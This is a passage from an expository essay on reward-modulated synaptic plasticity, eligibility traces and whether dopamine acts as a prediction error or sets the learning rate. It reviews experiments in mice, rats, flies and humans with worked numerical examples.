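| 0 s | 1.000 | +0.167 |
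| 1 s | 0.368 | +0.061 |
| 2 s | 0.135 | +0.023 |
| 3 s | 0.050 | +0.008 |

If dopamine dipped below its baseline by the same amount after two seconds, the weight would fall by 0.023. Izhikevich suggested using such dips to model punishment.

The trace lasts until the reward arrives because the model's neurons fire only about once a second. At that rate, one neuron fires by chance within 50 milliseconds after another only once in 20 seconds, so a second pairing usually doesn't occur during a delay of a few seconds. Earlier models needed the network either to stay silent until the reward came or to keep repeating the successful firing pattern. Izhikevich also made weakening slightly stronger than strengthening overall, so synapses with only chance pairings tended to weaken.

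The same scheme worked for groups of 50 neurons that represented stimuli or actions, and it reproduced the shift of the dopamine response from a reward to the cue before it. But Izhikevich expected the mechanism to fail if the brain represents an action by a high firing rate instead of precisely timed spikes, because neurons that fire fast produce many pairings by chance. He also said that, as of 2007, there was no direct experimental evidence for or against the model.

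### When scaling by reward fails

The comparison with REINFORCE showed that multiplying a Hebbian term by reward can fail even when there is no delay. For example, suppose a unit with x = 1 and α = 0.1 fires on half of all trials and gets a reward of 1 whether or not it fires. We can compare the simple rule with two others, one that subtracts the mean reward and one that subtracts the unit's mean activity.

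| Rule | Change after firing | Change after silence | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| α r x y | +0.10 | 0 | +0.05 |
| α (r − mean r) x y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α r x (y − mean y) | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Under the simple rule, the weight drifts upward by 0.05 per trial, and the drift speeds up as the unit fires more often, reaching 0.09 per trial when the unit fires on 90% of trials. Subtracting the mean reward removes the drift by allowing the modulator to be negative as well as positive. Subtracting the mean activity, as REINFORCE does, also removes it, but leaves the reward positive and allows the local term to be negative instead.

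The drift can also overpower a reward that does carry information. Suppose the unit gets 1 for firing and 2 for staying silent. It ought to fire less, but the simple rule still adds 0.1 after firing and nothing after silence, so the weight rises by 0.05 on average. Both corrected rules lower it by 0.025. The simple rule's average change is

α × (covariance of r and xy) + α × (mean r) × (mean xy)

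The covariance measures whether reward tends to be higher when the unit fires, and here it is −0.25. The product of the two means is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The rule therefore adds 0.075 of drift to −0.025 of useful learning.

In *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* (2010), Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner derived this split for every rule in which a success signal multiplies a Hebbian trace. They call the drift an unsupervised bias because it comes from what the Hebbian rule would do without reward. They then measured how much of this bias a network can have and still learn. Five model neurons received the same one-second pattern of input spikes on every trial and had to learn to fire at target times. At the end of each trial, every synapse received the same number, the neurons' average score minus its recent mean.

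One version of the network used STDP for the trace. Another used a rule called R-max, which subtracts the expected firing so that its trace averages zero. Frémaux and colleagues then added a constant to the success signal, so that it no longer averaged zero. A constant of about a quarter of the reward's standard deviation was enough to stop the STDP network from learning, and one of about −0.4 standard deviations left it worse than before training. Slower learning did not help, because the problem was bias, not noise. The neurons fired too late when the constant was negative and too early when it was positive, as they also do under STDP without reward. The R-max network lost some accuracy, but slower learning restored it.

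Subtracting a single running average of the reward fails when a network has to learn two tasks at once. Suppose the average reward is 0.6 for pattern A and 0.8 for pattern B. The overall mean is 0.7, so the success signal averages −0.1 on A and +0.1 on B, and the responses to the two patterns drift in opposite directions. In the simulations, this made small differences in reward grow until learning collapsed. With a separate average for each pattern, the STDP network learned at least 32 patterns together. A single average was enough if the network trained on one task for 500 trials before switching.

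A brain that relied on such a rule would therefore need something like the critic in the actor-critic method to predict the reward for each situation. Reward-modulated STDP can't train this critic, because it needs the critic's predictions to work. Frémaux and colleagues regard this as a serious argument against the rule as a model of the brain, though a critic could learn another way, such as by TD learning.

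In the formula η(1 + M)xy, reward is an optional modifier of learning. The constant 1 added to the success signal M lets the synapse learn without reward, but it also causes drift when the synapse has to learn from reward. Frémaux and colleagues therefore predicted that STDP would be absent at baseline dopamine levels in brain areas that learn from reward.

### Gating and signed modulators

A gating modulator acts as a rate modifier, whereas a signed modulator can also reverse the direction of a change. Frémaux and Gerstner fit both kinds into the same equation, M multiplied by a trace of recent Hebbian pairings, and list five choices for M:

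| M | Name of the rule | Can M reverse the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus mean reward | Covariance rule | Yes |
| TD error | TD learning | Yes |
| Reward | Gated Hebbian learning | Not if reward is never negative |
| Surprise or novelty | Surprise-modulated learning | No, if M measures only its size |
| A positive constant | Plain Hebbian learning | No |

Izhikevich's main simulation is gated Hebbian learning with sparse positive rewards. It avoids the upward drift because the average trace is slightly negative, so the product of mean reward and mean trace pushes all the weights down. Only the synapse whose pairings reliably come before dopamine has a positive covariance large enough to overcome this. A signal that never changes sign can therefore strengthen the connection that earns reward, provided that weights weaken by default. The method suits tasks in which one connection should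 grow and the rest should shrink, but it does not guarantee more reward in an arbitrary task.

The choice of M also affects how many trials learning takes. A covariance rule has to detect a correlation between reward and random variations in firing, which typically takes thousands of trials. Learning from the TD error took only tens of trials in *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons*, a 2013 paper by Frémaux and two colleagues. TD learning makes progress only while the average error differs from zero, whereas reward-modulated STDP works properly only once the average error has reached zero.

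Gating by surprise has a different use, which is to protect old memories. A plain Hebbian network changes its weights whenever neurons fire together, so routine events soon overwrite what it has stored. If plasticity also requires novelty, the network can store its first image of a banana without changing its weights every time another apple appears. This is a good reason for a brain to have a rate modifier, but it has little to do with whether the new object is rewarding.

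### Neuromodulators that change the direction

Frémaux and Gerstner review experiments in which the same pairing of spikes strengthened or weakened a synapse depending on which neuromodulator receptors were active. Neuromodulators therefore do more than set the rate of learning. In 2007, Seol and colleagues paired spikes in slices of rat visual cortex and found no lasting change unless they added a drug. Pairing strengthened the synapses when the drug activated one type of noradrenaline receptor and weakened them when it activated one type of acetylcholine receptor, whichever neuron fired first. The direction depended on the order of firing only when they added both drugs.

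Zhang and colleagues reported a similar reversal in 2009 in hippocampal neurons grown in a dish. Firing the receiving neuron first normally weakened the synapse but strengthened it when dopamine was present. In locusts, Cassenaer and Laurent found that octopamine, an insect chemical similar to noradrenaline, made synapses weaken whichever neuron fired first.

So neuromodulators can help set the direction of plasticity, at least when an experimenter applies them. However, drugs in these slices and cultures typically acted for minutes, and a drug applied in a dish does not signal reward. To show that a delayed reward can change a synapse, an experimenter has to deliver the neuromodulator briefly and at the right time.

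### Traces in real synapses

In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), Sho Yagishita and colleagues tested how the timing of dopamine affects synapses in the striatum, which receives dense dopamine input. They used light to activate dopamine fibres and individual synapses separately, and measured the size of dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron that receive most of its excitatory input. A larger spine usually means a stronger synapse. Dopamine made the spines grow only if it came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the synapse was activated. In the neuron's thin, distant branches, the enzyme protein kinase A became active only when dopamine arrived within this window.

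The 2014 result is direct evidence for a trace that lasts about as long as Izhikevich had assumed, but the window has a different shape. An exponential trace is largest immediately after the spikes, so immediate dopamine should have the greatest effect. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, specify that the effect occurs in striatal neurons with D1 receptors, one of the two main types of dopamine receptor. The 2014 result therefore does not show what dopamine does at other synapses.

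In 2015, Kaiwen He, Alfredo Kirkwood and colleagues found separate traces for strengthening and weakening in slices of visual cortex. Pairing spikes alone caused no visible change. If noradrenaline arrived within seconds, it turned the strengthening trace into a stronger synapse, while serotonin turned the weakening trace into a weaker one. In slices of prefrontal cortex, dopamine could also convert the strengthening trace, according to *The Role of Multiple Neuromodulators in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). *Norepinephrine potentiates and serotonin depresses visual cortical responses by transforming eligibility traces* (Hong, Mesik and colleagues, 2022) extended the finding from individual synapses to the responses of the visual cortex.

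Separate traces let a brain both strengthen and weaken synapses without a negative signal. If a synapse has a strengthening trace of 0.6 and a weakening trace of 0.4, one unit of noradrenaline raises the weight by 0.6, and one unit of serotonin lowers it by 0.4. Each chemical only gates its own trace and can't reverse it. But for the same activity in the two neurons, the chemical determines whether the weight rises or falls, so the two chemicals together act as a signed modulator. The Pearce-Hall model similarly uses separate excitatory and inhibitory associations.

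Dopamine in the hippocampus does not fit either scheme neatly. In *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine* (2015), Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen found that a synapse strengthened when they made the sending neuron fire 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakened when they made the receiving neuron fire 20 milliseconds first. But when they added dopamine after the second kind of pairing, the synapse strengthened instead.

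This should not happen under the simplest three-factor rule. A pairing that leads to weakening leaves a negative trace, and multiplying that trace by extra dopamine should weaken the synapse more. The result is also a problem for the view that reward sets only the rate of learning, because dopamine changed the outcome after the spikes were over. A model with separate traces could explain it if the pairing also left a strengthening trace, which dopamine then converts into a stronger synapse. Bathing a slice in dopamine takes minutes, so this experiment is better evidence about the direction of the change than about how long the trace lasts.

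### Traces that peak after a delay

Some synapses seem to change most when the third factor arrives after a particular delay. In the cerebellum, which helps to correct movements, one experiment found the most plasticity when the error signal came 120 milliseconds after the input. An experiment in the striatum found a peak at two seconds. Raharison Ralambomihanta, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning From the Past with Cascading Eligibility Traces*, propose that a chain of chemical reactions inside the synapse could produce such a peak.

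In their model, the input feeds a first trace, which feeds a second, and so on. Each one fades at the same rate a, and the synapse uses the last one to learn. With n traces in the chain, an event from t seconds ago counts in proportion to

tⁿ⁻¹ e^(−at)

which is largest at t = (n − 1)/a. To make six traces peak at two seconds, a has to be 2.5. The next table compares this chain, scaled so that its peak is 1, with an ordinary trace that has a time constant of two seconds.

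| Time since the event | Ordinary trace | Chain of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| 1 s | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 2 s | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 4 s | 0.14 | 0.22 |

If an error signal arrives two seconds late, an ordinary eligibility trace assigns most of the credit to activity just before the signal arrives. This matters a lot when new input keeps coming during the delay, but little when the neurons are mostly quiet, as in Izhikevich's network.

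Raharison Ralambomihanta and colleagues tested this in artificial networks that received a new image every 200 milliseconds. On handwritten digits, ordinary traces worked well with delays of up to two seconds, or ten images, but broke down at four seconds. Longer chains kept accuracy high with delays of up to ten seconds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ordinary traces lost accuracy at every delay tested, and the chains helped there too. In a simplified version of the video game *Space Invaders*, at the shortest delay, even the best chain reached only half the score of a network with perfect memory of the delayed input.

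The simulations also included delays of two minutes per layer, to represent chemical messages that travel slowly backwards along an axon. The image networks could still learn if their traces recorded only the 1.25% of images with the largest errors. Here a signal of importance controls what enters the trace, and a signed error later sets the direction of learning. The simulations show that a chain of reactions would be useful, but they don't show that synapses contain one of the right length.

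### Plasticity without firing together

Three-factor rules still assume that Hebbian pairing marks the synapse. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described a form of plasticity in the hippocampus that hardly fits this assumption. Some hippocampal neurons, called place cells, fire only when an animal is at a certain location. The researchers recorded from single neurons while mice ran on a treadmill, and injected current to cause plateau potentials, which are surges of voltage in a neuron's dendrites that last for hundreds of milliseconds. After only one or a few plateaus, the neuron became a place cell for the part of the track where they occurred.

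The inputs that strengthened had been active up to several seconds before or after the plateau potential. Hebb's postulate requires an input to help the neuron fire, but these inputs did not have to, and many came too late to have done so. The researchers called this behavioural-timescale plasticity and also produced it in slices, where there was no reward.

Whether this counts as Hebbian depends on the definition. Gerstner and colleagues call a rule Hebbian if it combines presynaptic activity with any state of the receiving neuron, including its voltage, and they accept that a connection can then strengthen without the two neurons firing together. On that definition, a plateau can be the second factor in a Hebbian rule with a very long trace. But in 2021, Aaron Milstein, Magee and colleagues found that plateaus strengthened synapses that were already weak and weakened those that were already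 strong. When the researchers changed the neuron's voltage between plateaus, the outcome did not change in the way a Hebbian rule would predict.

The fruit fly provides a clearer exception. A fly learns to avoid an odour that comes with an electric shock. This learning takes place in a part of its brain called the mushroom body, where neurons that respond to odours connect to output neurons, some of which make the fly approach. In 2015 Toshihide Hige, Glenn Turner and colleagues replaced the shock with direct activation of dopamine neurons. The synapses that carried signals about the paired odour weakened, while those for other odours changed much less. The paired odour's synapses still weakened when the researchers prevented the output neuron from firing.

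This rule needs presynaptic activity and dopamine but not postsynaptic spikes. It could take the form

Δw = −η M x

The fly has learned to associate an odour with a bad event, so the learning is associative without being Hebbian. It also requires dopamine. M is never negative in this formula, but the fly still learns to avoid the odour because the weakened synapse used to promote approach. Other dopamine neurons signal reward and act on output neurons that have the opposite effect on behaviour. The wiring can therefore determine how a fly responds to good and bad events, even if every synapse follows a rule that changes its strength in only one direction.

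The mammalian striatum has a related arrangement, in which neurons with D1 receptors mostly promote actions and neurons with D2 receptors mostly suppress them. In 2008, Weixing Shen, James Surmeier and colleagues reported that dopamine favours strengthening synapses through D1 receptors and weakening them through D2 receptors. Other chemicals cause the opposite change in each type of neuron, so synapses on both types can still strengthen or weaken. Yusuke Iino, Yagishita and colleagues found in 2020 that a brief dip in dopamine allowed the spines of D2 neurons to grow.

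This helps to settle whether synapses treat dopamine bursts and dips as opposites, which recordings from dopamine neurons could not do. A burst can strengthen the connections that promote an action, and a dip can strengthen those that hold it back. Dopamine then works as a signed teaching signal for the striatum as a whole, although each change alone looks like gated strengthening.

### How much changes without a reward signal

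Nobody has measured what share of the synaptic change in a living brain happens without reward, and experiments in dishes give different answers for different brain regions. The strongest evidence for learning without reward comes from the hippocampus. Zhang's hippocampal cultures contained no dopamine neurons, yet before any dopamine was added, their synapses strengthened or weakened depending on the order in which the neurons fired. In terms of the formula η(1 + M)xy, these synapses have a basic learning rate that does not require dopamine.

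Seol found the opposite in slices of visual cortex, where pairing did nothing without added drugs. In slices of prefrontal cortex, synapses needed dopamine to strengthen when the sending neuron fired first. But a synapse that needs a neuromodulator does not necessarily need a reward. Noradrenaline and acetylcholine also rise when an animal is alert or meets something new, so the visual cortex could learn from any event that gets the animal's attention.

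The striatum falls in between. Verena Pawlak and Jason Kerr found in 2008 that STDP in slices of rat striatum needed working dopamine receptors, although they added no dopamine. Frémaux and Gerstner point out that such slices probably contain a little dopamine already. If so, a low background level is enough for plasticity without a reward signal, which counts against the prediction that STDP should be absent at baseline. But John Reynolds and Jeffery Wickens's summary of many earlier experiments supports the prediction. In their summary, synapses weaken at low dopamine, strengthen at high dopamine, and don't change at an intermediate level or without dopamine. Experiments in slices can't settle the matter unless experimenters know which of these levels matches the baseline in a living animal.

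Many models of reward learning assume that nothing changes without reward, which leaves the question unaddressed. In *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning*, Kerr, Grayden and colleagues (2014) criticise this assumption in models of experiments where monkeys earn rewards by raising the firing rate of a single cortical neuron. If the same synapses also change without reward, modellers have to explain why those changes do not overwhelm the effect of reward.

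## Does dopamine set the learning rate? Experiments from 2002 to 2026

### One chemical for the error, another for the rate

In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the brain uses a separate neuromodulator for each of the main quantities in a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a teaching text from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), summarises the scheme. In this scheme, dopamine carries the prediction error δ, acetylcholine sets the learning rate α, and serotonin sets the discount factor γ. Noradrenaline sets the "inverse temperature" β, which determines how strictly choices follow estimated values. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, under the usual formula an agent picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 5.

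Doya's scheme therefore includes both a signed teaching signal, carried by dopamine, and a rate modifier, carried by a different chemical. If he was right, anyone who says that reward only sets the rate of learning is confusing the two chemicals.

In 2005, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed another division of labour, in which acetylcholine signals expected uncertainty and noradrenaline signals unexpected uncertainty. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, illustrate expected uncertainty with a coin toss. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, and seeing more tosses will not help. Unexpected uncertainty arises when the world may have changed, for instance if somebody has swapped the coin. Under Yu and Dayan's proposal, dopamine does not need to set the learning rate either.

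### Why the best learning rate changes

Suppose a feeder gives an animal 10 drops of juice on average, with a standard deviation of 5. After each visit, the animal moves its estimate of the average a fraction of the way towards the amount it just received. That fraction is the learning rate. Later, the average jumps to 20 drops without warning.

| Learning rate | Typical error of the estimate before the jump | Average estimate five visits after the jump |
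|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 drops | 14.1 drops |
| 0.5 | 2.9 drops | 19.7 drops |

The slow learner is more accurate while nothing changes, because it averages over many visits. The fast learner's estimate shifts with every lucky or unlucky visit, but it has almost caught up five visits after the jump. An animal that learned slowly in stable periods and quickly after a change would do better than either.

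A surprising visit that brings 20 drops could be luck, in which case the animal should mostly ignore it, or it could be the first sign of a change. To set its learning rate well, the animal needs some idea of how noisy its world is and how often it changes, as well as the size of the surprise.

Engineers have an exact solution for the case where the noise follows a bell curve, called the Kalman filter. Its learning rate is

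α = U / (U + N)

where U is the learner's uncertainty about the average and N is the noise in single outcomes, both measured as variances. If U = 9 and N = 1, the first outcome is very informative and α is 0.9. That outcome reduces U to 0.9, so the next learning rate is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. More noise lowers the rate, and a suspected change raises it again by raising U. Whether the outcome was pleasant does not enter the formula. The formula also leaves the direction of the update to a signed error, the outcome minus the estimate.

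### How people adjust their learning rates

In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues tested whether people adjust their learning in this way. Volunteers chose repeatedly between two options. In one phase the same option stayed more likely to pay, and in another the better option switched every 30 or 40 trials. The volunteers gave recent outcomes more weight when the better option kept switching. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, followed the estimated rate of change.

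Experiments of this kind keep people in one environment for a long time, so they cannot show whether people work out the right learning rate afresh or remember it. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities with a crab-fishing game. A boat took each player to one of six places around an island. The player dropped a cage, saw where five crabs came out of the sand, and moved the cage for the next drop. The learning rate was the distance the player moved the cage towards the crabs, as a fraction of the distance between them.

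The places differed in two ways. In some, the crabs' average position varied widely from one visit to the next, but on any one visit the crabs kept close to it. In others the average position hardly varied between visits, but the crabs scattered widely around it. The two variances always added up to the same total, so the first error on a visit had the same distribution everywhere. With illustrative variances that add up to 10, the Kalman filter gives these learning rates:

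| Place | Variance between visits | Variance within a visit | After 1st drop | After 2nd | After 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Medium noise | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| High noise | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Fifty people played the first version and 53 played a second one in a brain scanner. Their learning rates fell during each visit, as the formula recommends, but levelled off at around 0.3 instead of approaching 0. The players learned which place needed which rate. On the first move after returning to a place, before they could have judged its noise from the current visit, they moved the cage further in the low-noise places than in the high-noise ones. This difference grew reliably with practice in the second version. In the first, it appeared only in the later half of the game, but the change between halves was not statistically significant.

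The best-fitting model started each visit with a learning rate specific to the place, then adjusted it according to recent errors. Surprise therefore explains only some of the variation in the players' learning rates, since they started with a suitable rate before anything surprising had happened. The game also illustrates how the rate of learning differs from its direction. A player who misses the crabs needs to know whether they came up to the left or the right, and cannot learn this from the reward, which is the number of crabs in the cage.

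Simoens and colleagues found that activity patterns in the central orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, gradually came to distinguish places that needed different learning rates. The patterns differed as soon as players saw where the boat was taking them. In the ventral striatum, the part of the striatum that contains the nucleus accumbens, activity tracked the size of players' errors. The response to the first error of a visit changed between the two halves of the experiment only in the low-noise places. The scanner measured blood oxygen, so these results don't show what dopamine was doing there.

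### Drugs and the size of an error

Even if dopamine carries an error, the brain could build a learning rate into it by measuring the error relative to how much rewards usually vary. Suppose a reward is £10 larger than predicted. That error is two standard deviations if the standard deviation of rewards is £5, but only two thirds of one if it is £15. The brain would therefore make a smaller update in the second case, exactly as if it had used the unscaled error and a lower learning rate. In earlier recordings, dopamine neurons in monkeys scaled their responses in this way.

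Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2017, *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*) tested whether this scaling depends on dopamine. Participants saw a cue indicating whether the rewards in a series had small, medium or large variation (a standard deviation of £5, £10 or £15), then guessed the size of the next reward. Before the task, each participant had taken sulpiride, which blocks D2 dopamine receptors; bromocriptine, which activates them; or a placebo.

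Participants on sulpiride guessed less accurately than those on placebo. According to the best-fitting model, 8 of 19 people on sulpiride did not scale their errors, compared with 2 of 20 on placebo. In the placebo group, activity in the midbrain and ventral striatum rose more steeply with the error when rewards varied less. Sulpiride weakened this effect in the midbrain.

The evidence suggests that dopamine contributes to scaling, but it is weak. Bromocriptine had no significant effect on scaling, and sulpiride did not reliably change how accuracy depended on the amount of variation. The groups' initial learning rates did not differ significantly either. The drugs also act for hours on D2 receptors throughout the brain, including those on dopamine neurons, so the experiment cannot show whether they changed the signal dopamine neurons send or how other neurons respond to it.

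Recordings from monkeys are hard to interpret for a related reason. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, showed two monkeys new pictures that each predicted a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of a large drop of juice rather than a small one. The dopamine response began to reflect a picture's value about a fifth of a second after the picture appeared, and the differences between pictures became clear after about six presentations of each. An earlier part of the response reflected only novelty and faded as the pictures became familiar.

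Lak and colleagues fitted six learning models to the responses of 70 neurons. The best model had a term for novelty and a learning rate that rose and fell with the size of recent errors, as in the Pearce-Hall model. This does not show that dopamine set the rate, because a dopamine neuron that signals a picture's value will change its response quickly whenever the brain is learning that value quickly, whatever controls the speed. The novelty response is a better candidate for a rate modifier, since it was the same for good and bad pictures, but only an experiment that changes that response could show that it affects learning.

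### Mice that had never done the task

Coddington and colleagues made the strongest case that dopamine itself sets the learning rate. Most experiments on dopamine use trained animals, but they used mice that had never received water in the apparatus before the first trial. On each trial, a thirsty mouse with its head held still heard a half-second tone. One second after the tone ended, it received a tiny amount of sweetened water, whatever it did.

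The mice could not earn more water, but they learned to collect it sooner. After the tone, they prepared by licking, moving their whiskers and shifting their bodies, and they reacted faster once the water arrived. A statistical model based on both preparation and reaction explained an average of 69% of the variation in how long a mouse took to collect the water. Preparation alone explained 51% and reaction alone 46%.

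Coddington and colleagues compared two explanations of this improvement. In value learning, the mouse learns how much reward the tone predicts, and licks more as the prediction rises. In policy learning, it adjusts its licking directly according to how well the last attempt went. With equal numbers of adjustable parameters, the policy-learning model fitted the nine mice's behavior better.

They then built a more detailed policy model, a network of 50 artificial neurons whose output controls how likely a simulated mouse is to start licking. Its rule descends from Williams's REINFORCE. For the connections that produce preparatory licking, it has four factors:

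Δw = η × β × e × P

Here η is the basic learning rate, e is an eligibility trace and P is a performance error. The model scores each trial as exp(−t/500), where t is the number of milliseconds the mouse takes to collect the water. A time of 200 milliseconds scores 0.67 and one second scores 0.14. P is positive if the mouse did better than expected and negative if it did worse.

The remaining factor, β, represents dopamine. It equals 1 plus a quantity between 0 and 3, so it cannot be negative and works like 1 + M in the earlier formula η(1 + M)xy. But β multiplies a rule that already contains a signed error. Without P, a network that used only the joint activity of neurons would have no signal of whether the mouse's last attempt was better or worse than usual. The model therefore supports the claim that dopamine modifies the learning rate, but not the claim that learning is otherwise purely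 Hebbian. It also does not specify which neurons in a real mouse would carry P.

The artificial dopamine signal looks like a reward prediction error even though the model never computes one. It is the sum of the simulated mouse's reaction to the water and the change in its tendency to lick when the water arrives. Once the mouse has learned to lick in advance, expected water changes its behaviour less than unexpected water does, so the signal is smaller. Recordings alone therefore cannot show whether dopamine acts as the error or sets the learning rate. When Coddington and colleagues used the same signal as the error instead of the learning rate, the network learned much less well.

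### Larger dopamine responses and slower mice

The researchers recorded the activity of dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens of the same nine mice. The axons' response to the tone grew over 800 trials, but their response to the water did not shrink significantly. A TD error at the water should have shrunk as the tone came to predict the water.

Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials took longer to collect it after 700 trials (r = 0.81) and prepared less for it. If the size of the dopamine response were the size of the error that drives learning, these mice should have learned more than the others.

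This seems equally hard to reconcile with dopamine setting the learning rate, since a higher rate should also speed up learning. Coddington and colleagues' explanation depends on the rest of their model. A simulated mouse that reacts strongly to the arrival of water has a large dopamine signal from the start, and its strong reaction leaves less need to develop preparatory licking. Simulations with weaker and stronger reactions produced a similar correlation (r = 0.73). So the early dopamine response may reflect how a mouse reacts to water rather than cause its slower progress. With only nine animals, the measured correlation is also very imprecise, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.96.

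### How to tell a rate from an error

To separate the two possibilities, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons at the moment the water arrived. They did this in one group of mice only on trials in which the mice had licked before the water came, and in another group only on trials in which they had not.

If a mouse already does everything right, licking early on every trial, random variation can only make it slower than usual, so its performance errors will tend to be negative. The errors of a mouse that never prepares will tend to be positive, because variation can only make it faster. Real mice lie between these extremes, but Coddington and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated errors from licking and collection times. Errors were negative on average after early licking and positive on average without it.

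Suppose the errors are −0.2 and +0.2, and the tendency to lick early normally changes by 0.1 times the error. Extra dopamine could double the learning rate, or it could add 0.3 to the error.

| Effect of the extra dopamine | Change on a trial with early licking | Change on a trial without early licking |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Doubles the learning rate | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Adds 0.3 to the error | +0.01 | +0.05 |

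If dopamine sets the learning rate, mice stimulated after early licking should lick early less often, because they learn more from outcomes that are worse than expected. Mice stimulated on trials without early licking should lick early more often. If dopamine adds a positive error, both groups should lick early more often. If dopamine reinforces whatever the mouse has just done, as in Thorndike's law of effect, the first group should lick early more often and the second less often.

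The result matched that prediction. By trials 600 to 800, the five mice stimulated after early licking licked less in advance than the six stimulated on the other trials (p = 0.002). Their dopamine responses to the tone were also smaller, with a reported average of 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 in the other group. However, the direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because the graph of these responses shows much smaller differences from unstimulated mice, on a scale that extends only half a standard deviation either way.

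The direction of the effect depended on how strong the stimulation was. In this experiment, each burst lasted 150 milliseconds and roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to water. The researchers then gave four new mice a 500-millisecond burst at higher power after early licking. In other mice, bursts of this kind had produced dopamine responses about five times as large as water did. The new mice licked in advance more than unstimulated mice, reversing the earlier effect.

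A separate test gave a similar contrast. The researchers flashed a light before stimulating the dopamine neurons and gave no water. After five days of about 150 trials a day, mice that received large bursts had developed a dopamine response to the flash, but mice that received bursts close to the natural size had not. A TD model predicts that both groups should develop one. When the researchers left out an expected large burst, dopamine did not dip, although the model predicts that it should.

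Coddington and colleagues conclude that natural dopamine bursts set the learning rate, while much larger ones also act as a positive error. They therefore object to the longer stimulation that Steinberg and colleagues used. But if they are right, the brain can treat dopamine as an error, and it is uncertain how large a burst must be to have that effect. The groups of mice were small, and the central prediction depends on errors that the researchers had to infer from behaviour.

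In *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, from the same laboratory, Dudman reports that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of reward, at both natural and greater strengths, can be enough to start and maintain reward-seeking. This complicates the view that dopamine only sets the learning rate, because a signal that only scales other learning should not reinforce behaviour by itself, unless the animal's own errors already favour that behaviour.

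### Rats that learn faster when the world changes

Mah and colleagues instead found a situation in which animals change their own learning rate, and then measured dopamine. A rat started each trial by putting its nose in a port. A tone signalled which of five amounts of water was on offer, from 5 to 80 microlitres. The water came after an unpredictable delay, and on 15 to 25% of trials it never came. The rat could give up at any time and start again.

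The offers came in hidden blocks. Low blocks contained only the three smallest amounts, high blocks only the three largest, and mixed blocks all five. Rats started new trials sooner when recent offers had been good, so the pause before each trial showed how much reward they expected from their surroundings. Across 347 rats, the most recent offers influenced the pause more in the first ten trials of a mixed block than in the last ten. The rats therefore learned faster just after a hidden change.

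The best explanation of the data was that rats learned faster after a specific kind of surprise, an offer that changed their belief about which block they were in. Two other models fit less well. A Pearce-Hall model sets the learning rate by the size of the previous error, and another model raises the rate for large rewards because they attract attention. Large and small offers are equally common at the beginning and end of a mixed block, so both models predict about the same learning rate throughout, but the rats' learning rate changed.

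For example, suppose a rat has heard only low offers for some time, then hears the tone for 80 microlitres. Low blocks never contain that amount, so the block must have changed. Thirty trials later, after a run of both very small and very large offers, the rat hears the same tone. The offer may be just as far above the recent average, but the rat learns nothing new about the block from it. Mah and colleagues compared trials with similar reward prediction errors and found that rats changed their pauses more when the offer had also changed their beliefs about the block. This was true for both positive and negative errors.

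This finding supports one part of the LessWrong reader's claim, that something other than reward can speed up learning after both good and bad events. It also refines the claim, because unusually good or bad events affected the rats' learning less when the rats already understood their situation.

Mah and colleagues then measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of 14 rats. The release behaved like a signed error, rising for large offers and falling for small ones. A 20-microlitre offer, which occurred in every block, produced more dopamine in low blocks, where it was the largest offer, than in high blocks, where it was the smallest.

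If dopamine were the error multiplied by the learning rate, the same error should produce a larger dopamine response early in a mixed block than late. Suppose an offer is 20 microlitres better than expected, and the learning rate is 0.4 early in the block and 0.2 later. The product would fall from 8 to 4. But in recordings from 994 sessions, the relation between dopamine and the error was no steeper early in a block than late, for either positive or negative errors.

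Dopamine release still depended on how uncertain the rat was that water would come. The longer a rat had waited, the less likely water became, and the more dopamine it released when a cue finally announced the water. The rats' beliefs about the hidden block strongly affected their behaviour but did not change how dopamine responded to an offer.

### Whether the mice and the rats disagree

| | Coddington and colleagues | Mah and colleagues |
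|---|---|---|
| Animals | Mice new to the task | Rats expert at the task |
| What they had to learn | How to collect water quickly | How rich the current block was |
| Measure of learning | Licking before the water | Pause before the next trial |
| Dopamine measure | Activity of dopamine axons | Dopamine release |
| Reason for the change in learning | Added dopamine | Hidden changes in the offers |

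Coddington and colleagues added dopamine and looked at how learning changed, while Mah and colleagues waited for learning to speed up and checked whether dopamine had changed with it. Both results could be right if dopamine multiplies the update and some other signal multiplies it again after a change in the world. The dopamine response to a given error would then be the same early and late in a block, but extra dopamine would still make an animal learn more. However, the rat experiment rules out a simple version of the rate account, in which an animal always learns faster by releasing more dopamine.

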